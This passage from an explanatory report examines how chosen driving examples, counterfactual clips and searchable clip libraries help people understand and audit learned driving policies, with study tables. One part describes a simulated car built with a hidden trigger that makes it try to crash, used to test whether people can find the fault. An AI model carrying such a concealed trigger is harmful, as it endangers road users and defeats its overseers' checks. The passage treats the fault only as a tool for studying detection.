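Choosing the most revealing board was easy because the researchers knew the correct score for every move. A carmaker would first need a good measure of safety in each situation, which is hard to develop. A single board can also mislead. If an update helps a lot in one rare situation and does slight harm in many others, the example with the biggest difference will show only the improvement.

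Recent driving research suggests that updates can cause failures. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two learned planners on one type of recorded driving after another. The planners, which choose a car's path from the positions of other road users, then drove through 56 simulated scenarios. To pass, a planner had to avoid causing a collision, stay on the road, drive in the right direction and make at least some progress. In the table, *replay* means that training adjusted only a small added part of the network and mixed in some earlier recordings.

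| Planner and type of update | Passed before | Passed before, failed after | Failed before, passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, whole network | 32 | 19 | 4 |
| PlanTF, replay | 32 | 9 | 5 |
| Diffusion Planner, whole network | 48 | 14 | 3 |
| Diffusion Planner, replay | 48 | 1 | 2 |

Even the update in the last row, which raised the total from 48 to 49, broke a scenario that had worked before. Retraining a network on one type at a time does unusual damage to its earlier performance. Training on everything together recovered much of the loss, so these figures don't show how often commercial updates go wrong.

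An overall score can hide changes in a policy's behaviour. *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions* (2026) compared two versions of a planner that both scored 0.937 out of 1 over 12,146 scenarios. The newer version made more progress but did worse on collisions and on time to collision. These differences were under 0.01 on each measure and cancelled out in the total, so a buyer who saw only the total would not know about them.

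*ContinualDrive* did not have people judge its planners. The obvious next experiment would show people the scenarios in the third column of the table and ask whether they would accept the update. These scenarios would be informative because the new version is already known to fail them.

### What would have happened otherwise

Examples can also show what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, made these *counterfactual demonstrations* in a highway simulator. At a chosen moment, their program makes the car take its second-best action, then lets the policy drive on for several steps. The viewer sees the real car in green and the alternative as a red outline that splits off from it. If the green car stays behind a truck while the red one changes lanes and gets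 boxed in, the viewer can see the advantage of staying behind the truck.

The researchers trained three policies with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right. People saw four situations for each policy and had to work out which of two things it gave more weight to. The table gives the share of correct answers among the 115 people in the first study. "Reward bars" are charts of the policy's expected reward of each kind.

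| What people saw | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 31% |
| Counterfactual demonstrations | 42% |
| Reward bars | 45% |
| Both | 64% |

The combination was clearly better than either part alone, and a second study with 49 people gave almost the same results. The sample question in the paper offers two answers, so guessing should be right about half the time. By that standard, only the combination did better than guessing, although Amitai and colleagues describe each explanation by itself as better than random.

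In the second study, more than half of the participants ranked the combination last, and 57% preferred the counterfactual demonstrations, which had led to the fewest correct answers. As in the grid world, people's preferences poorly predicted what helped them.

All three policies had the same penalty for crashing, so the studies tested whether people could recognise a driving style, not whether they could spot careless driving. Changing one action also often makes little difference, because the policy returns to its original plan.

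A different kind of counterfactual changes the situation and leaves the choice of action to the policy. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) alters a game screen just enough to make the policy act differently. If Pacman takes the short route once the ghost is removed, it was probably avoiding the ghost. In a car, removing a pedestrian from the picture could show whether the policy was braking for the person or for a nearby shadow. No clip of the real drive can show this. Huber and colleagues found that their examples helped people understand strategies in Pacman, but they did not test driving.

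*D'BEAST* (2026) explains a simulated driving agent's decision by finding the bad training experiences that led to it. For 25 of the 47 decisions it examined, removing a single bad experience changed the agent's choice. The agent stored its experience in a table, where the effect of a single experience is much easier to trace than in a neural network with millions of weights.

### Who chooses the examples

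In all these methods, a person or program chooses what people see. When the choice is based on the policy's own values, the examples leave out hazards that the policy doesn't recognise. Rare hazards may never be recorded in the first place.

Participants in the Pong experiment mostly didn't trust the policy less when a state was missing from the examples, although observers are supposed to notice such gaps. Interpreting a gap is even harder with a real policy. In the highway experiment, the researchers reduced 1,000 critical moments to ten. If none of the ten shows a car cutting in, an observer can't tell whether the policy doesn't treat that as critical, it never happened in the recording, or a similar moment was chosen instead.

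Letting people ask for examples avoids part of this problem. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system in which people use menus to describe a situation, such as starting in lane 1 behind another car and ending in lane 4, and then see matching clips. The researchers tested it on a simulated car with a hidden fault: it drove normally until it was in lane 2 directly above another car on the screen, and then tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students tried to find the trigger. Eight could search for clips, and the other five got a fixed series of 40 chosen for their importance.

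| | Had the right trigger among their first ideas | Gave it as their final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could search for clips | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Fixed series of clips | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The final scores don't prove that searching is better, because the study had so few people. How the students' ideas changed along the way is more informative. Most of the students with the fixed series began with the right idea but abandoned it because they couldn't call up a case to test it. One said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence." Those who could search looked for clips that might prove them wrong, and six of the eight revised their first idea.

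These students had studied AI and knew that the car had a fault. An ordinary buyer would first have to suspect a problem and then think of the right question. The system also searches recorded drives, so it can't return a failure that has never been recorded.

Shen, Wijayaratne and Driggs-Campbell (2021), in *Building Mental Models through Preview of Autopilot Behaviors*, suggest letting people drive the car while the system tells them what it would do, so that they could check its behaviour at a junction that worries them. In a small test, ten people watched videos instead of driving. The five who saw previews later predicted the timing of lane changes better, with an average error of 0.67 compared with 1.09. But the researchers weighted each error by the person's confidence, and people who saw previews were less confident. If the researchers multiplied error by confidence, lower confidence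 accounts for much of the improvement. The controller in the test was also not a learned policy.

It also matters whether people remember the examples. They might remember clips better than people remembered the manual in the cruise-control study that Walker and colleagues describe, but the critical-states experiments tested people in the same session in which they saw the examples, so they don't show how well people remember them later.

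Developers also have a reason to choose unrepresentative examples, because flattering ones help sell cars. A developer could use the method that finds the clearest disagreements between two versions just as easily to find the ones in which the new version looks best. An outside examiner could prevent this by fixing the list of situations in advance, as in a human driving test, and requiring the developer to show what the policy does in every one. The list would then include a stopped school bus whether or not the policy's outputs marked it as critical.
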